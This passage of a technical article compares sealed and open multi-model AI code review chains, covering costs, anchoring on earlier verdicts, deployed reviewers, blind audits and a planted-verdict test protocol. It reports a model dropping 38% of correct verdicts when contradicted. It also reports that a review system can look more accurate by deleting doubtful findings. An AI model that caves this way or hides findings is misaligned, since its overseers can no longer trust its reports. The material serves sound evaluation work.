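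The full comparison needs a few more assumptions. The small model wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes and the larger one 5%, and these mistakes are unrelated. Seeing an approval also reduces wrong rejections by 48%. A review costs 10 cents from the small model and $1 from the larger one. Any rejection sends the change back, and an open chain stops at the first one.

| Design | Flaws that get through | Sound changes rejected | Cost per 1,000 changes | What the record shows |
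|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, small model first | 14 | About 110 | $930 | One independent verdict and one that may be a copy |
| Open, larger model first | 12 | About 90 | $1,090 | The same, with the weaker model deciding last |
| Sealed | 8 | About 130 | $1,100 | Two independent verdicts, with disagreements unresolved |
| Sealed, then one revision | 9 to 16 | About 70 | $1,260 | Two independent verdicts and a reason for each change |

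The last row depends on how the reviewers resolve their disagreements, which arise on 20 flawed changes and about 126 sound ones. The table assumes they withdraw half of the mistaken rejections. If they also withdraw one of the 20 correct rejections, 9 flaws get through. But Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 38% of its correct verdicts when a supposed expert contradicted it. At that rate, 16 flaws would get through, more than with either open chain.

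The team can prevent much of this by requiring a rejection to stand as long as its test still fails. A reviewer could then withdraw a mistaken complaint but could not be persuaded to drop one about a flaw that anyone can reproduce. Sealed verdicts with this kind of revision seem best for payment code, though fixing a typo in a help page may not even need a second reviewer.

### When the earlier reviewer is right

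Showing the larger model correct approvals reduces false alarms. In this example, the small model approves 810 sound changes. The larger model would reject about 40 of them without seeing the approvals and 21 after seeing them. Showing approvals lets through 6 more flaws but avoids 19 unnecessary rejections. This is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does less than about three times the harm of a false alarm, which is unlikely when the flaw charges customers twice.

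A correct finding can help even more if the larger model makes the final decision alone. Suppose that without seeing the small model's review, the larger model catches 72 of the 80 flaws the small model found and 12 of the 20 it missed, for a total of 84. Seeing the correct findings raises the 72 to 78, but seeing the mistaken approvals lowers the 12 to 6. The total is still 84, so a test that counted only the total would show no effect. If the larger model instead gave its own verdict before reading the findings, it could catch 78 + 12 = 90.

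In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) measured both effects in a simulated supply chain. Six agents each handled one step and filed a report, and an AI auditor had to name the step where a defect had entered. Arslan deleted the clause in the reports that named the suspected step and changed nothing else.

With reports from GPT-4.1 Mini agents, deleting the clause raised the auditor's accuracy from 4% to 45% when the agents' suspicions were wrong. When they were right, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%. Arslan calculates the net effect as

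Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(right) × Δ(right),

where Δ(wrong) and Δ(right) are the changes in accuracy in each case. With a gain of 41.2 points and a loss of 14.7, deleting the clause helps if the agents are wrong more than 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2) = 26% of the time. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the gain was 23.1 points and the loss 30.0, so the threshold rises to about 57%.

In a second simulation of a software delivery chain, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 48 and 61 points when the agents were wrong and did not measurably reduce it when they were right. Arslan thinks the software records contained enough other evidence to locate the defect. A team with good tests and logs is therefore less likely to lose accuracy by hiding conclusions. Arslan suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the conclusions can stay in the record without being shown to the auditor.

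### Sealed review in deployed systems

Most working systems with published descriptions combine sealed and open stages. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers working at the same time in separate sessions. A coordinator then reads their findings, removes duplicates and false positives, and decides whether to approve. The coordinator runs on the strongest models, and cheaper ones do most of the specialist work.

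The seven specialists can't copy one another, but they answer different questions. For example, the documentation reviewer's approval of a payment change is no evidence that the retry logic works. The coordinator can read the source code when it is unsure, but it always sees the specialists' findings first.

Over 30 days, the system reviewed about 48,000 proposed changes at an average of $1.19 per review. Engineers can force an approval, and did so for 0.6% of changes. Cloudflare counted 159,103 findings, but that count doesn't show how many bugs the reviewers missed.

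Anthropic's *Code Review* also runs a separate step after its parallel agents to check each suspected bug against how the code behaves. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. It never approves or blocks a change, so a person remains responsible for the decision. According to Anthropic's announcement, the share of the company's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool internally. These figures don't measure how many of the comments were correct.

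A third arrangement is closer to a sealed vote. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on the user forum of the coding-tool company Cursor, quotes the company's description of its code reviewer at launch. Eight passes examined the code change in parallel, each seeing the parts of the change in a different random order. The system dropped any bug that only one pass had found, and another model checked the rest. If the passes all use the same model, they amount to far fewer than eight independent votes. The system also discards any real bug that only one pass notices.

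Repeat reviews are harder to seal. When an engineer updates a change, Cloudflare's coordinator receives its own last review and a list of its earlier comments. It needs these to check which problems the engineer has fixed, but they could anchor its review of the new version. A team could have a fresh copy of the coordinator review the new version first, then compare the results with the old comments.

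### What a reviewer can infer from being asked

The cheapest sealed design runs the small model first and calls the larger one only if the small one approves. In the worked example, this costs $930 and lets through 8 flaws, as long as the small model's approval doesn't influence the larger model's review. But if the larger model has been given the rule, it can infer that approval from being called. Only 20 of the 830 changes it reviews (2.4%) are flawed, compared with 10% of all changes.

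Many chains instead send the costly model only the changes that the cheap one flags as suspicious. In this example, the larger model would receive 170 changes, of which 80 (47%) are flawed. A reviewer with this information has good reason to expect a flaw, and an instruction such as "examine this escalated change" reveals the earlier verdict almost as clearly as the word "reject".

Alarms strongly influenced Arslan's auditor. In 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm, it never reported a defect. When there was no defect but an agent had raised an alarm, it blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases with one set of agents and 63% with the other. This auditor read the alarms, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would infer just from being called.

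A weaker hint may do little harm. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that some of the misclassified marketing messages were revisions, without showing the earlier label. It corrected 23.0% of the mistakes, compared with 21.6% when it wasn't told.

The simplest precaution is to send every reviewer the same message, whatever route the change took, with no mention of stages or escalation. The team can also choose reviewers by a fixed rule. Cloudflare runs a full review on any change that touches security-related files, affects more than 50 files or is over 100 lines long. Very small changes get two agents, at an average cost of 20 cents instead of $1.68. The reviewer can see the size of the change anyway, so this routing reveals no earlier opinion.

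### Random blind audits

If the larger model sees only the changes that the small model finds suspicious, nobody learns which flawed changes the small model approved. In the example, 20 flawed changes would go straight into the product, and the chain's records would not show that they were flawed.

A random blind audit also sends some approved changes to the larger model, with the ordinary message and no sign that they are audits. If the team audits 10% of the 830 approvals, the larger model reviews 83 more changes, about 2 of them flawed. The share of flawed changes among all those it reviews falls from 47% to 32%, so a request for review is weaker evidence that a change is flawed.

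An audit this small would catch only one flaw on average. The larger model would also wrongly reject about four of the sound changes, so a person has to check its rejections before counting them as the small model's mistakes. Even if a perfect auditor examined 100 approved changes and found no flaws, the true flaw rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The team can learn more by auditing doubtful cases at a higher rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used this method on a system that checks medical claims. A second model re-judged 300 claims the system had accepted and gave a different verdict on 11. A clinical expert reviewed those 11, plus 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

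To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, each of the 89 must represent 289 / 89 = 3.25 claims. If the expert had found two errors among the 89 and five among the 11, the estimate would be 2 × 3.25 + 5 = 11.5 errors in 300, or 3.8%. Counting seven errors in 100 would have given 7%, which is too high because doubtful claims were overrepresented in the sample.

Audits should also cover findings that a later reviewer deleted. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) points out that a review system can make its reports look more accurate by deleting doubtful findings, and nobody will know how many of those were real. Cloudflare's coordinator and Cursor's majority vote both delete findings, so a random sample of the deleted ones should go to a fresh reviewer.

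### A test for order effects

Before testing, the team needs changes whose flaws it already knows. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built such a set from vulnerabilities in Airbnb's records that outside researchers, hired testers or the company's engineers had confirmed. Each flaw had to be present in the code just before its repair and absent just after, which gives a flawed version and a repaired one to compare.

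Their reviewer did not know about the flaw, and a separate AI judge decided whether the reviewer's findings would have dealt with it. The best model found 57% of the flaws when it reviewed the 40 changes that introduced them. The best result was 69% of 49 flaws when the reviewer searched the code as it stood just before the repair. The 80% assumed for the small payment model is therefore generous, at least for security flaws.

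The team can then give each reviewer every change under the following conditions, always in a fresh session:

1. With no earlier verdict. The team should do this twice.
2. A flawed change with a planted approval, which is wrong.
3. A flawed change with a planted finding that correctly identifies the flaw.
4. A repaired change with a planted finding of a flaw that is no longer there.
5. A repaired change with a planted approval, which is right.

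The planted text should look like a real reviewer's output, because tone and claimed expertise affect how much a model defers. The team should also run the whole chain with real verdicts, once with the small model first and once with the larger one first, because planted verdicts measure how strongly a reviewer reacts to an earlier verdict but not how often the earlier reviewer is wrong.

For each condition, the team counts corrections and induced errors separately. A correction is a change that the reviewer judged incorrectly when blind but correctly after seeing the earlier verdict. An induced error is the reverse. Overall accuracy can hide both, as when the larger model caught 84 flaws both with and without the small model's output.

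The second blind run shows how often a reviewer changes its answer by chance. Suppose the reviewer catches 120 of 200 flawed changes in the first blind run. Of those 120, it misses 8 in the second blind run and 26 after seeing a planted approval. The approval therefore accounts for about 18 of the 26 misses. Kwon found that this variation can be large. Two setups with identical stored prompts for their first pass found a planted defect in 15 and 20 of 24 attempts.

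A reviewer's tendencies can also hide the effect of a false note. For example, a model that already flags nearly everything can't flag much more after a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore compare verdicts after a false note with verdicts after a true note about the same code, and measure how far the false note shifts them towards its claim. They do this separately for false assurances and false alarms.

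Adding test cases helps more than repeating runs. Kwon tested reviewers on 8 cases, three times each. In one comparison, two blind passes found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. A reviewer that finds a defect once usually finds it again, so repeated runs on the same case are not independent. If they were, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017), but when Kwon treated each case as one observation, p rose to 0.0625.

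Kwon also compared a second pass that saw another model's list of findings with one that did not. The pass that saw the list found the defect in 18 of 24 attempts, compared with 22 of 24 for the other. This difference is too small to show whether seeing the list did any harm. Neither kind of second pass lost a planted defect that its first pass had found.

Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 cases would be enough to detect a large effect. The payment team would need many more to detect a moderate one. If an earlier approval turned 10% of verdicts from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the team would need about 300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

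The team should repeat the test whenever it replaces a model or rewrites a message, since Shahriar and colleagues found that an earlier label can shift different models' answers in opposite directions.
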